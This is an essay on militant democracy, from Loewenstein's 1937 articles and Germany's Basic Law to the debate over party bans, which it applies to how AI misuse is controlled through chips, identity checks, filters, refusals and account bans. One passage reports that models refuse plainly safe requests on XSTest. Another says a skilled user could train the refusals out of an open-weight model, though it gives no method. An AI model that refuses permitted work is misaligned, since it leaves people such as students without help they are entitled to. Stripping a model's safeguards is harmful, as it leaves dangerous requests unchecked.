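# Militant Democracy and the Restriction of Dangerous AI Uses

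## What militant democracy is, and how AI misuse is controlled today

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict political rights in advance to stop people from using them to abolish it. Its best-known measure is the party ban, in which a court or government dissolves a political party, usually seizes its assets, and forbids anyone to found a successor. Germany has written the doctrine into its constitution, and Israel, South Korea and Taiwan have their own versions.

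Artificial intelligence (AI) misuse controls are the laws, company rules and technical measures meant to stop people from using AI to do serious harm. Governments and companies now impose them because a few people could use a freedom everyone shares to do irreparable damage, a concern the founders of militant democracy would have recognised. The controls also give those who run them the power to watch people, refuse their requests and exclude them. Democracies have used protective powers of this kind for almost ninety years, at times with dreadful results.

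### Fascism as a technique

The term "militant democracy" comes from Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who emigrated to the United States in 1933 and set out the idea in two articles in 1937. In the first, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (Loewenstein, 1937), he counted twelve constitutional governments left in Europe, including Estonia only with reservations.

Loewenstein concluded that fascism was a method of getting and keeping power, which a democracy could study and block. "Fascism simply wants to rule," he wrote. Mussolini had marched on Rome before his movement formulated a programme, and Franco was fighting for Spain without offering one. If fascism were instead a change of spirit that remakes the world, as liberalism had been, resistance would be wasted effort. Fascism was spreading through countries that had so little in common that the usual explanations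 did not fit. Belgium and France had long practice in governing themselves and no thwarted national ambitions, yet he thought them the democracies most exposed. Economic misery did not explain the spread either, since the depression was already lifting.

He called democracy's own machinery "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city," and described the method roughly as follows. A movement repeatedly attacks real faults in the democratic system, along with a few scapegoats (Jews, freemasons, bankers, chain stores). It organises as an ordinary party and claims every right that ordinary parties have. Its deputies obstruct the legislature, and the resulting paralysis seems to confirm the propaganda. Meanwhile, the stewards who keep order at party meetings grow into a uniformed private army, which frightens opponents and makes recruits more loyal to the party than to the state. The movement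 can delay its open bid for power until the state is too weak to resist.

Loewenstein's warning example was the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that Hitler ended in 1933. He blamed its collapse on an excessive respect for legality, but he also reports that Weimar had protective laws. Parliament passed one in 1922, after the assassination of the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, but Bavaria defied it and unfriendly judges weakened it. A decree against political uniforms lasted less than two months in the spring of 1932, and the state governments were too divided to enforce it. According to the Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Self-protection mechanisms of the Basic Law* (2024), a lecture on the German constitution, several states banned the Nazi party in 1922 and a nationwide ban followed its failed putsch of 1923. Parties evaded the state bans by moving their activities to states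 without one. Weimar therefore failed at least as much in enforcing laws as in making them. Loewenstein partly concedes this near the end of his second article, where he writes that the best statutes are worthless without the will to use them.

His argument also depends heavily on the claim that fascism had no real ideas. He recognised this, and raised the objection that earlier bans had failed. Germany outlawed socialism from 1878 to 1890 and the Social Democrats came back, and the tsars outlawed communism but lost their empire to it. He answered that ideas survive suppression, but that fascism was a technique, which would not survive once people recognised it and fought it as one. This is hard to accept, because two pages before he denied that fascism was an ideology, he had listed the beliefs that fascist movements shared across Europe, including antisemitism and the leadership principle,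 and had remarked on how uniform they were. The narrower claim that a state can take away a party's private army, whatever happens to the beliefs behind it, holds up better.

Loewenstein argued that democracies should make every effort to survive, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles." He pointed out that they had suspended rights during the World War and few people had objected, and he said they were now at war again, this time within their own borders.

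### The countermeasures of the 1930s

By 1937 most of Europe's remaining democracies had begun passing laws to defend themselves. *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (Loewenstein, 1937) sorted these laws into fourteen groups, and the table gives the main ones. The paper also covered treason laws, bans on glorifying political criminals, and special police departments to watch anti-democratic movements.

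| What governments restricted | Some of the countries and dates |
|---|---|
| Subversive parties and associations | Finland 1930, Czechoslovakia 1933, France 1936 |
| Political uniforms, badges and flags | Sweden, Norway and Denmark 1933, Belgium and the Netherlands 1934, Britain 1936 |
| Party militias and private military training | Belgium 1934, France 1936 |
| Private weapons | Czechoslovakia 1923, Belgium 1934, Britain 1937 |
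| Misuse of parliament | Czechoslovakia 1933 (members of banned parties lost their seats), Belgium 1937 (no by-elections staged for publicity) |
| Incitement against a race, creed or political group | Czechoslovakia 1933, the Netherlands 1934 |
| Provocative marches and the wrecking of meetings | Britain 1936 |
| Attacks on democratic institutions in speech and print, and false rumours | Czechoslovakia 1923, Finland 1934 |
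| Party activity by public officials | Finland 1926 and 1934, Denmark 1932 |
| Subversive propaganda among soldiers | Belgium and Britain 1934 |
| Propaganda and agents from abroad | Switzerland 1935, Czechoslovakia 1936 |

Party bans gave governments the most discretion. Legislators usually avoided defining a subversive party, leaving the government to decide which parties were subversive, and parties could appeal to a high court only in some countries. Membership was generally enough for guilt, even without proof that the member knew the party's aims. Loewenstein most admired the Czechoslovak statute of October 1933, which let the government dissolve any party whose activity it considered "apt to endanger" the republic. The state could then confiscate the party's property and keep its members out of public office, and the police could watch its sympathisers. A Supreme Administrative Tribunal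 made the final decision.

Banned parties still came back under new names. The French Croix de Feu reappeared as the French Social Party. In Czechoslovakia, Konrad Henlein rebuilt the dissolved German National Socialists as a legal party, which won 44 seats in 1935, one fewer than the leading Czech party in government. Loewenstein argued that the threat of the 1933 statute had at least made Henlein obey the law and go without a militia.

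He found speech the hardest subject because judges had to separate unlawful slander of the state from lawful criticism, and he admitted that the line between them was "exceedingly dim." The rules for soldiers were flawed because legislators had aimed them at communists, even though fascism had more admirers among the officers.

How much did all this achieve? Loewenstein credited the laws with keeping fascists within the bounds of ordinary politics. But by his own account the Swedish, Norwegian and Danish movements had never won a seat in a national parliament, so the uniform bans there had little to suppress. Czechoslovakia settles nothing either way, since Germany destroyed it from outside in 1938 and 1939. Finland is his best case. Its government crushed the Communist party with emergency laws that the far-right Lapua movement had pressed for, then turned the same laws on the Lapuans when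 they attempted an armed rising in their turn, and the country remained a democracy. (He praised Estonia too, although its president was by then ruling through a single party.)

### What West Germany wrote down

The Parliamentary Council, which drafted West Germany's Basic Law in 1948 and 1949, took up Loewenstein's reasoning. Carlo Schmid, a leading member, told the council that a democracy need not supply the means to abolish it, and that people must have the courage to be intolerant of those who would use democracy to kill it. Four provisions of the Basic Law put this idea into practice.

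Article 9(2) of Germany's Basic Law prohibits associations that break the criminal law or work against the constitutional order or international understanding. Interior ministers impose these bans, and have imposed more than 150 by one count cited by the Katholische Akademie in Bayern. Article 18 applies to individuals. Anyone who abuses freedoms such as those of the press, assembly or association "in order to combat the free democratic basic order" forfeits them (*Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany*, official translation, 2012). Only the Federal Constitutional Court can declare a forfeiture, and it never has.

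Article 21 covers political parties that seek to undermine or abolish the same order, or that endanger the existence of the state. Here too the Constitutional Court decides, and it has banned two parties, in 1952 and 1956. Under the amended text, as extracted by the Bundeswahlleiterin (the federal election authority) in *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), the Court can also take the milder step of cutting such a party off from state funding.

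Articles 9, 18 and 21 restrain citizens, but Article 79(3), which lawyers call the eternity clause, restrains those who govern. It forbids parliament to amend away human dignity, democracy, the rule of law, the republic, the federal system or the welfare state, however large the majority. The drafters had reason to want both kinds of restraint, because Hitler had risen through a party and then taken dictatorial power through an act of parliament.

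The "free democratic basic order" that Articles 18 and 21 protect is narrower than the constitution as a whole. In 1952 the Federal Constitutional Court listed eight principles as its minimum content. The court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) reduced these to three: human dignity, democracy (citizens take part as equals and the state is accountable to them) and the rule of law (independent courts hold the state to its own laws). A German party may therefore campaign for a monarchy, even though Article 79(3) would stop parliament from establishing one. The judges kept the definition narrow because they saw the party ban as the "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one" that a democratic state has.

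### Following one dangerous request

Suppose a man wants to make a nerve agent and hopes an AI chatbot will tell him how. Quite a few people could stop him, and some of them made their decisions long before he started typing.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for American lawmakers, distinguishes seven kinds of actor that a law can target: chip makers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, the firms that build applications on the models, the platforms that support or spread them, and end users. Legislatures and governments can intervene earliest at the chips and the models. Export controls determine who can buy the chips, and licensing or compulsory testing would determine which models reach the public. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulate the developers of frontier models (the most capable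 ones at a given time) fairly lightly. They require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to obtain a licence.

The US government has gone further in at least one case. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reported that the government had blocked foreign users from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release that June. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* describes what seems to be the same episode, but says Anthropic itself suspended Mythos after officials raised security concerns. Either way, people who had asked for nothing dangerous lost access. Curl and Rozenshtein treat this as a general drawback of acting early. In their account, measures further from the user are blunter because whoever applies them can't see what any one person is trying to do.

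Next the man needs an account, and the company controls who gets one. Since 8 July 2026 Anthropic's policy has allowed it to ask users of its consumer plans for a government identity document and biometric data. Business customers are exempt. Techzine noted that the policy allows these checks in "certain circumstances" without defining them. The law also partly shapes the company's decisions, since the Miami Herald traced the change to a wave of state and national laws that require platforms to check users' ages. An identity check attaches a name to a question about nerve agents, which makes the later steps more effective, but it does not block the question.

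An automatic filter, a separate program that sorts text into harmless and suspect, may check his request before it reaches the model, and may check the model's answer before it reaches him. The company chooses what the filter looks for. Because the filter checks everybody's messages, this is general monitoring, as opposed to surveillance of named suspects. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because its developer trained it to decline such requests. Models also refuse some harmless requests, so a chemistry student may be turned down just as the would-be poisoner is. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a set of test questions called XSTest, on which models refused plainly safe requests that merely touched on a sensitive topic.

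If he keeps trying, the company can close his account. It has then written the rule, detected the breach and imposed the penalty, and it normally hears any appeal as well. It can also report him, which passes power to the police. Its own policy, as well as the law, determines how freely it may do so. According to a short web notice, *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), Anthropic will now hand over personal data and conversations on a "good faith belief" and no longer waits for a subpoena. The notice is a second-hand summary, so the exact scope of the change is uncertain, but such a rule would let the company decide without a judge.

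The criminal law comes last. Police investigate, prosecutors charge and a court decides, so the man gets a hearing, to which he had no right at any earlier stage. But this may happen only after the harm is done. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention is most valuable where a harm is irreversible, but warn that it requires lawmakers to predict harms and tempts them to forbid too much. Loewenstein also faced the problem of timing. He judged the ordinary criminal codes quite adequate against an armed uprising, but argued for new laws because of everything a movement could lawfully do before one.

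Most of these barriers depend on the man using a company's service. He could instead download an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can copy and run, and which its maker can no longer monitor or withdraw. He would then avoid the identity check, the company's filter and the account ban, and with some skill he could train the refusals out. The remaining controls are the maker's earlier decision whether to release the model, and the criminal law. Curl and Rozenshtein note that open-weight models keep power from collecting in a few hands but also make dangerous users harder to stop. Taking capabilities away from attackers tends to require a central authority strong enough to enforce the rule, which is one reason Curl and Rozenshtein would rather strengthen defences where possible.

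### Authoritarian drift

A central authority of that kind may not keep to its original purpose. Authoritarian drift is the gradual turning of powers created to protect a democracy against lawful opposition or ordinary citizens. Loewenstein described a fast example, though he did not use the term. In May 1933 the Austrian chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, outlawed all subversive movements, apparently impartially. Nine months later he crushed the Socialists, a party intensely loyal to constitutional government, and set up a one-party state. Finland had passed similar laws three years before and remained a democracy. Whoever controls a filter that searches for questions about nerve agents could change its list to search for questions about a protest march. Which features made such powers safe in some countries and dangerous in others?

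## Whether a democracy may restrict freedom to preserve itself

The question of whether a democracy may hold protective powers at all comes before the question of which ones are safe. Loewenstein treated the emergency of the 1930s as reason enough to hold them, and Nitzschner notes in *Democratising militant democracy?* that Loewenstein never gave the doctrine a systematic moral justification. Political philosophers have since tried to supply one, and much of that work is recent.

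A state that bans a party to save democracy takes away some citizens' chance to vote for what they want. If the state does nothing, the party may win and take that chance away from everyone. The measures that protect a democracy may therefore be undemocratic themselves, which the political scientist Alexander Kirshner calls the paradox of democracy's self-defence.

### Tolerating the intolerant

Karl Popper, an Austrian-British philosopher, put the best-known argument for restriction into a footnote of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, locates it in note 4 to chapter 7 and adds that Popper barely returned to the subject. With its unstated premise filled in, the argument is short:

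- If a society tolerates even the intolerant, and is not prepared to defend itself against them, they will destroy it and tolerance along with it.
- A tolerant society is worth keeping.
- So a tolerant society may claim the right to suppress the intolerant when it has to.

In the passage reproduced in *On the Paradox of Tolerance*, Popper wrote that suppressing intolerant philosophies "would certainly be unwise" as long as argument and public opinion can keep them in check. He claimed the right to suppress them because the intolerant might denounce all argument, forbid their followers to listen to it, and teach them to reply with fists or pistols. Mounk argues that Popper was not advocating censorship, which seems right about ordinary times, though Popper did reserve suppression as a last resort.

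Popper's argument works well against a movement with a private army, but that is the easy case, since even the firmest opponents of militant democracy let the state punish violence. A society can also tolerate every idea and still defend itself by punishing acts, so tolerating opinions does not leave it as helpless as the first premise suggests. His footnote does not help with the hard case, a party that debates politely, obeys the law and plans to stop holding elections once it has won one. One could say that rational argument has failed against such a party once voters start coming round to its side, but the state would then gain the right to suppress the party just when it had become popular, and a ban would override the largest number of voters.

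In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls separated the question of whether an intolerant group may complain of not being tolerated from the question of whether others may suppress it. He thought the group could not complain, because it would be demanding a liberty that it denies to others. But its members are still citizens with equal liberty, and Rawls would let others limit that liberty only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. He also expected life under free institutions to win some of the intolerant over, which is a reason to wait before restricting them.

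Rawls's test is stricter than Popper's, because refusing to argue would not be enough to meet it. But it leaves open how good the evidence of danger must be and who must be convinced by it. Rawls seems to have known this. Schupmann, in *Militant Democracy and Political Liberalism*, quotes him as calling the matter a "practical dilemma which philosophy alone cannot resolve."

### Rights that a majority cannot vote away

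Benjamin Schupmann thinks philosophy can go further than that, and he uses Rawls's later work to do it. His example is Hungary, where the Fidesz party won free and fair elections in 2010 and then used legal means, including constitutional amendments, to limit speech, redraw electoral districts in its favour and weaken the courts. Because Hungarians could still vote, a theory that defends only the right to vote would not cover most of what happened.

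His argument begins with the deep disagreement in a free society about religion and how to live, which means that no law's authority can rest on one group's beliefs. Rawls had proposed a thought experiment for finding rules that everyone has reason to accept. Each citizen has a representative, and the representatives must agree on a constitution without knowing whom they represent. A representative who wrote Catholicism into the law might turn out to represent an atheist. The safest course is to secure for everyone the rights they need to pursue the life they value. Rawls's list includes freedom of thought and conscience, freedom of association, the political liberties, the integrity of the person and the rule of law.

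Schupmann concludes that these rights come before majority rule, because they give people who lose a vote a reason to accept the result. In his view, an electorate acts under the constitution and has no authority to abolish them, so a state may put them beyond amendment, as Germany did with its eternity clause. But such a clause protects nothing once a governing party has filled the constitutional court with loyalists and can undermine the rights through ordinary legislation. Schupmann would therefore also let a state keep a party that would do this out of power. He follows the philosopher Jonathan Quong in calling this containment, and it applies even where "no law is being broken and no harm will directly follow," so it includes the polite party that Popper's footnote does not cover.

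Schupmann limits the power with safeguards. The state may restrict organisations but not their members' other basic rights. It must act publicly, give good reasons and be subject to checks and balances, and those affected must be able to appeal.

Schupmann believes that this approach avoids the paradox because the state limits political rights for the sake of something more fundamental. It doesn't quite succeed, because the list of basic rights he quotes from Rawls includes the political liberties and freedom of association, and a party ban takes away some of both. To escape the contradiction, he would have to rank the rights on that list, which he doesn't do.

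The argument also has a problem with consent. Schupmann distinguishes the electorate from "the people," who he says would never authorise anyone to abolish their basic rights, but he accepts that this people has no material existence. Their refusal is a thought experiment in which nobody took part, and in practice a constitutional court decides what they would refuse. His argument is stronger when he points out that today's majority is not everybody. Voters who abolish free speech or independent courts also bind the people who will later want to vote that majority out.

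### Antidemocrats as fellow citizens

Kirshner reaches a narrower conclusion in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014). He starts from the premise that people who want to abolish democracy have the same interest in taking part in politics as other citizens. He argues that the state may step in when a group threatens other people's participation, and then only to restore it.

Kirshner's examples of undemocratic groups include the Nazi party and the American Democratic Party between the Civil War and the 1960s, according to Duke Today's *New Book Looks at Political Ethics of Undemocratic Groups and Democracy* (2013). Such groups excluded people from membership and used violence and intimidation to keep them from the polls. Yet he thinks the United States was right not to disenfranchise the Dixiecrats, the Southern Democrats who opposed their party's civil rights programme in the late 1940s.

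Kirshner admires the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which he discusses in a chapter of *Militant Democracy and Its Critics* (Malkopoulou and Kirshner, 2019). The act gave the federal government control over changes to state election rules, so that states could not keep inventing new ways to stop Black citizens from voting. Segregationists could still vote, campaign and hold office, and lost only the power to take the vote away from others.

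Some interventions go further and limit what antidemocrats themselves may do. Kirshner accepts that these leave a country less democratic in one respect, even when doing nothing would have been worse. He therefore wants them to stop once everyone can take part again, instead of going on to perfect the democracy. Malkopoulou (2022), in *Theories of democratic self-defence*, asks whether a state can justify violating antidemocrats' rights in the way that people justify other moral wrongs committed in an emergency. If it can, it would presumably still owe the people it wronged at least an explanation and a way back into politics afterwards.

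The Voting Rights Act is a favourable example, however, because the federal government had authority over the states whose rules it was checking. When a party is about to win the national government, there is usually no higher authority to step in, and by the time the party blocks anyone's participation, it may control the police and the courts. Kirshner's limits make abuse less likely, but they also delay the response.

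Nitzschner worries instead that a state that treats its present institutions as the minimum democracy requires can end up repressing people who want to replace them with more democratic ones. Bastiaan Rijpkema, a Dutch theorist who defines democracy by its ability to correct its own decisions, concludes that the state could repress opposition to voting itself. The objection applies less to Kirshner, because he grants that choosing officials by lot would also respect citizens' equal interest in taking part.

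### Kelsen's sinking ship

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, rejected every version of the doctrine of militant democracy in 1932, a few months before Hitler took power. He acknowledged that democracy is the form of government that defends itself least against its adversaries, but he thought that a democrat who resorted to dictatorship to save democracy would already have given it up. "One has to remain faithful to one's flag, even when the ship is sinking," he wrote, and he hoped that the idea of liberty would rise again. He was still defending this position in the 1950s, after the Nazis had persecuted him for his Jewish origins.

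*The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (Baume and Ragazzoni, 2026) traces this stubbornness to Kelsen's wider theory. Kelsen was a relativist who thought nobody could prove a political value absolutely right. It follows that nobody may impose a law on unwilling people merely because it is correct. The best available justification for a law is that it suits as many people as possible, so the majority must decide. A government that suppresses what most people want is claiming, like an autocrat, to know better than they do. Minorities have free speech and the chance to become the majority later, and Kelsen believed that democratic politics tends towards compromise with them. The one limit he set was that the state may forbid force, but not the peaceful expression of opinions.

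Baume and Ragazzoni find weaknesses in most of Kelsen's argument. He admitted that spreading an idea can be hard to distinguish from preparing a coup, but he never explained how to tell them apart. Some religious and linguistic minorities have no realistic hope of becoming the majority. Kelsen also gave little reason to expect a majority to compromise with people it can safely ignore, and some conflicts over ultimate values leave no room for compromise.

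Kelsen's own premises can also be used against him. He held that a minority must have a "full opportunity of becoming the majority." A majority that votes to end elections destroys that opportunity for good, so loyalty to majority rule does not obviously require a democrat to respect that vote. Kelsen could answer that the vote may well be wrong, but that nobody has the democratic authority to overrule it. This seems to be his real disagreement with Schupmann, who thinks that a constitutional court has that authority.

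Kelsen's sinking ship, a democracy whose majority has turned against it, is unusual. The two parties that West Germany banned in the 1950s had nowhere near majority support, so the court was not defying most voters when it dissolved them. It did deny two minorities the chance to win more support, which Kelsen also objected to, but this is less serious than overruling a majority.

Few theorists now accept Kelsen's whole argument. His relativism went out of fashion after 1945, when many people blamed it for Weimar's collapse, and even his admirers leave it out. His fear that a democracy could come to resemble the enemies it fights has lasted better. Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton who defends some militant measures, advises sceptics to start with this fear, because the danger is real. Kelsen argued from principle, so evidence that bans succeed would not have changed his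 mind.

Pankakoski (2025), in *Battle, competition, and game*, suggests that the contradiction looks so sharp because Loewenstein's successors talk about defending democracy as if it were a war. He prefers to compare it with regulating a market. A competition authority may remove a firm that is trying to abolish competition, and this seems contradictory only to someone who thinks markets should have no rules. The comparison helps, but it is imperfect because a market regulator does not normally sell anything, whereas the politicians who ask for a party ban are often competing with that party for votes.

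### Who counts as an enemy?

That conflict of interest is central to the objection that Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman published in 2017. They agree with Kelsen that a free people must accept some political risk, and they add an argument about the choice of enemy. As Baume and Ragazzoni report it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. To exclude someone as an enemy of democracy is to decide where the political community ends.
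2. No democratic procedure can coherently make that decision, and no earlier rule can settle it.
3. The decision therefore always contains "an irreducible element of arbitrariness."
4. Whoever makes it can go on to exclude an ever wider range of competitors, including some who threaten only the government.

Critics argue that militant democrats may end up damaging democracy themselves. Governments have used powers meant to defend the state against rivals who threatened nobody, as Dollfuss did in Austria. Whether militant democracy must lead to such abuse is still an open question.

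Baume and Ragazzoni argue that democratic procedures can help a democracy defend itself. They cite a law that Swiss voters approved in February 2020, which extended the country's ban on racist discrimination to cover sexual orientation and so drew a line between acceptable and unacceptable public speech. The example is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the law banned a kind of conduct without removing anyone from politics. Its opponents could campaign against it before the vote and can still campaign to repeal it. Excluding a party is harder to undo because it changes who competes in the next election.

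A better reply is that a state can write down its rules before a dispute begins and have independent judges apply them. The German court's three principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law are the kind of prior rule that Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman think impossible. Nitzschner observes that the recent minimal definitions of democracy determine both when a state may intervene and when it has gone far enough.

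Verfassungsblog's *Defending Democracy Against Itself* (2026), an essay by the legal scholar Bojan Bugarič, describes two cases of how courts have handled such restrictions and presents both as warnings. Someone asked Slovenia's Constitutional Court to ban the Left and the Social Democrats, two ordinary parties, as threats to the constitutional order, and the court rejected the petition as unfounded. In Romania, by contrast, the Constitutional Court excluded Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian candidate, from the presidential election after he had won the first round, and many people found its reasons unconvincing. The Slovenian case shows how readily people try to use such bans against ordinary rivals, but also that a court can refuse to allow it.

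Courts and published criteria reduce the discretion but don't remove it, and some of it passes to the judges and whoever appoints them. But judges in ordinary criminal cases must also interpret words like "reasonable" and "dangerous," and few people call the criminal law arbitrary for that reason. Unavoidable arbitrariness is a strong objection only if there is a lot of it or if the people it harms cannot challenge it.

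States can reduce it further by restricting acts instead of excluding people. It is easier to prove that a party ran a militia or kept voters from the polls than that its members are enemies of democracy at heart. The two camps nearly agree on this. Pankakoski counts Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman among those who would prohibit certain actions rather than certain actors, and Kirshner praises the Voting Rights Act for the same approach.

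A party ban restricts a person less than the loss of all political rights does. Kjartan Koch Mikalsen, a Norwegian philosopher, discusses this distinction in the Blog of the APA's *Democratic Self-Defense* (2025) and credits it to Müller. A member of a banned party can still vote, speak and join another party. Someone who has lost all political rights can do none of this through the political system, so the state has done to that person what it feared the antidemocrat would do. Müller would restrict individuals only in exceptional circumstances, when they have large resources and are about to subvert democracy, and only for a limited time and in limited ways. He opposes lifelong exclusion and the removal of citizenship, which amounts to a kind of civic death.

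Rules about acts, though, do not reach a party that behaves impeccably until it wins. Pankakoski points out that the threat of a ban gives antidemocratic parties a reason to keep their statements vague, so a court may catch only the clumsy ones. A state often has to choose between rules that are less arbitrary and rules that let it intervene earlier.

Defenders also reply that doing nothing is a choice. If officials could have stopped a party from abolishing elections and decided not to, they share some responsibility for the outcome. Schupmann goes further and holds that inaction in the face of an existential threat degrades democracy at least as much as the measures critics attack. As a general claim this is too strong, because a ban takes away people's rights at once and for certain, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never come, and a state that waits can sometimes still act later.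 Baume and Ragazzoni more soberly describe a choice between the risk that antidemocrats meet no resistance and the risk that those in power use the instruments of defence against whoever challenges them. A government does not escape responsibility by waiting, but that does not establish which risk is greater in a given country, and banning a party is not the only alternative to doing nothing.

### Distrust of voters, and the case for reform

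In their 2018 article *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence*, Anthoula Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman object to militant democracy because they find in it an elitism that excludes people. They think Loewenstein was fairly open about his distrust of ordinary voters, and they see a politer version of that distrust in recent liberal theories that prefer unelected institutions to popular judgement. Their own standard is non-domination, roughly the idea that no group should live at the mercy of another. By that standard, a majority has no right to exclude a section of the voters, even antidemocrats.

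They agree with Kelsen up to this point but find him too formal, because equal rights on paper do little for people whose circumstances prevent them from using them. So they draw on twentieth-century thinkers such as Alf Ross and Hermann Heller to propose a social model of self-defence, in which the state protects democracy by reducing inequality. Mikalsen supports a similar approach and cites research linking rising inequality to falling trust in democratic institutions, and concentrated wealth to disproportionate influence over lawmaking.

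Critics have turned the charge of elitism back on the social model. A government that redistributes money to stop people from voting for demagogues seems to treat their opinions as symptoms of poverty. Mikalsen answers that anyone can be swayed in non-rational ways, and that officials have a duty to keep democratic institutions stable. This answer is reasonable, but a defender of party bans could give it too. If guarding against a weakness that everyone shares does not insult voters, then neither do constitutional limits that are written in advance and applied to every party alike.

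The remaining part of the elitism charge is about who makes the decision. The best answer to the arbitrariness objection was to let independent judges decide, but they are the sort of unelected officials whom Malkopoulou and Norman distrust. Politicians are more accountable to voters but have more to gain from excluding a rival, and no arrangement completely removes both problems.

The social model also offers no defense against an antidemocratic party that may win an election in six months, because redistribution takes years. Schupmann presses this point against the critics and reports that two of them, who want to widen popular participation instead, acknowledge it.

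Bugarič also prefers reform to bans, and he holds liberal elites largely responsible for the rise of the populists they now want to exclude. In his account, these elites spent decades moving the most important economic decisions to central banks, courts, regulators and international bodies. Voters found they had little influence, and populists promised to give them back control. A party ban lets the elites blame somebody else and put off the reforms that might have won those voters back. It also takes another decision away from voters, which confirms what the populists have been telling them. Alternative for Germany (AfD), the far-right party that some German politicians want to ban, had the support of about a fifth of the electorate when he wrote, and a ban would not make those voters disappear.

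This is a good argument against relying on bans, but a weaker one against ever having them. Even if established parties brought the danger on themselves, it could still be real, and minorities who had no part in creating it might suffer most. A government can also ban a violent organisation and reform its housing policy in the same year. Bugarič is right that politicians may not bother with reform once they have a ban, but that is a claim about political habits, and his essay offers little evidence that bans cause the neglect. His further claim that no true democrat could support militant democracy in principle relies on Kelsen and has the same difficulties.

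### Citizens as defenders

People who argue over whether militant democracy is elitist assume that officials do the defending. Müller disputes this in *Citizens as Militant Democrats* (2022), calling "courts or the people" a false choice. Militant democracy relies on state institutions, but citizens can take part if they can distinguish threats to democratic essentials from political questions on which reasonable people disagree. A proposal to stop some citizens from voting is such a threat, whereas even a harsh proposal to cut immigration may be ordinary politics. He suggests that citizens' assemblies could help to draw such distinctions for a wide audience.

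An assembly of ordinary people would partly answer Malkopoulou and Norman, since it is hard to call such a body an elite. It could still be manipulated. Kirshner warns that the people who design a lottery for choosing officials can rig it against equality, and the same would apply to whoever chooses an assembly's members and frames its question. Müller gives assemblies the modest job of clarifying the issue, and a court could still decide the case.

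Müller is much warier of citizens who act on their own. The German Basic Law allows for resistance in defence of the democratic order, and people might block an extremist party's congress in that spirit, but he doubts that they would restrain themselves. He would accept civil disobedience only when citizens believe that the responsible institutions have truly failed to grasp a threat. He would also require them to keep it tightly limited and to explain publicly what would make them stop, which many governments have failed to do when using emergency powers.

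### What both sides could accept

Kelsen would refuse any restriction on peaceful politics, and Bugarič would probably refuse most of them. The moderate defenders and the other critics are closer together than their labels suggest. From what they have written, one can put together a set of conditions that most of them could live with, even if the critics agreed only because the state already has these powers:

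- The state punishes violence and intimidation under the ordinary law, whoever commits them. Kelsen would agree to this one.
- The law says in advance what it protects, and keeps the list short. People remain free to campaign for a very different democracy, including one without the present institutions, as long as everyone could still take part in it.
- Argument and ordinary political competition come first, and the government deals with the grievances that feed an antidemocratic movement without waiting for the movement to become dangerous.
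- Restrictions target what organisations do. Members keep their vote and their other rights, and the state prefers milder steps where they would be enough. Mikalsen's example is to let a party exist but deny it registration for elections.
- An independent body decides, in public and with reasons, and the losing side can appeal. The party's competitors do not judge the case.
- The restriction lasts no longer than the danger, and officials treat it as a loss to democracy even when they are sure it was necessary.

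These conditions would not settle every case. A party might obey every law, announce that it will abolish free elections, and lead the polls. Schupmann would let a court keep it off the ballot, while Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman would let it run and accept the risk that it wins.

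## Which AI restrictions raise the same problem as a party ban

A party ban takes a choice away from voters, often at the request of the party's rivals. The man who wants to make a nerve agent is not standing for election, and stopping him takes no choice away from any voter. Other misuses of AI come closer to politics, so it helps to sort them by what the user is trying to do:

- Harming people or infrastructure, for example by making a pathogen, breaking into a power company's computers, or producing sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people).
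- Manipulating political opinion, for example with a fake recording of a candidate or thousands of invented supporters.
- Seizing power or entrenching it, whether through a coup or through an incumbent's use of AI to make defeat impossible.

Some cases belong in two groups, such as a sexual deepfake of a candidate that appears a week before the vote.

### Ordinary harms

A state can justify most restrictions on harming people or infrastructure the same way it justifies laws against murder, burglary and harassment. It has to show that the act injures someone and that forbidding it is a reasonable way to prevent the injury, whatever the offender thinks of democracy. Even Kelsen allowed the state to forbid force, so the strictest critic of militant democracy need not object to a law against poisoning a reservoir.

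As a rough test, a restriction raises the same problem as a party ban if it would make no sense in a country without elections. Dictatorships also have good reason to forbid homemade nerve agents, but they have no use for a rule against parties that plan to abolish elections, because such a rule depends on a view of what democracy is and who is trying to end it.

A law against "degrading" fake images would also cover a satirical cartoon of a minister, but drafters can avoid this by limiting the law to sexual images. It is harder to write a law against hacking that spares a researcher who breaks into a voting machine to show that it is insecure. The researcher and the attacker do much the same thing and differ mainly in what they do afterwards.

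### Persuasion and power

Using AI to manipulate opinion is different because it resembles ordinary campaigning. Campaigners exaggerate, frighten people and tell different voters different things. To enforce a restriction, somebody has to decide which persuasion counts as manipulation, and that decision may affect who wins.

In *Digital Militant Democracy* (2026), the legal scholar Michalina Marcia uses the title phrase for states' growing efforts to defend elections against AI-enhanced manipulation. She considers a constitutional response both necessary and dangerous. Her main example is the decision of Romania's Constitutional Court in December 2024 to annul the first round of the presidential election, partly because opaque digital campaigning had given one candidate an unfair advantage. She asks who should decide that a campaign warrants intervention, and whether they should judge it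 by the number of voters it reached, the amount of false material or the timing. She warns that unless these questions are settled in advance, the tools that protect one election could be used to silence the opposition in another. A party could even circulate a deepfake of itself to provoke a court into intervening.

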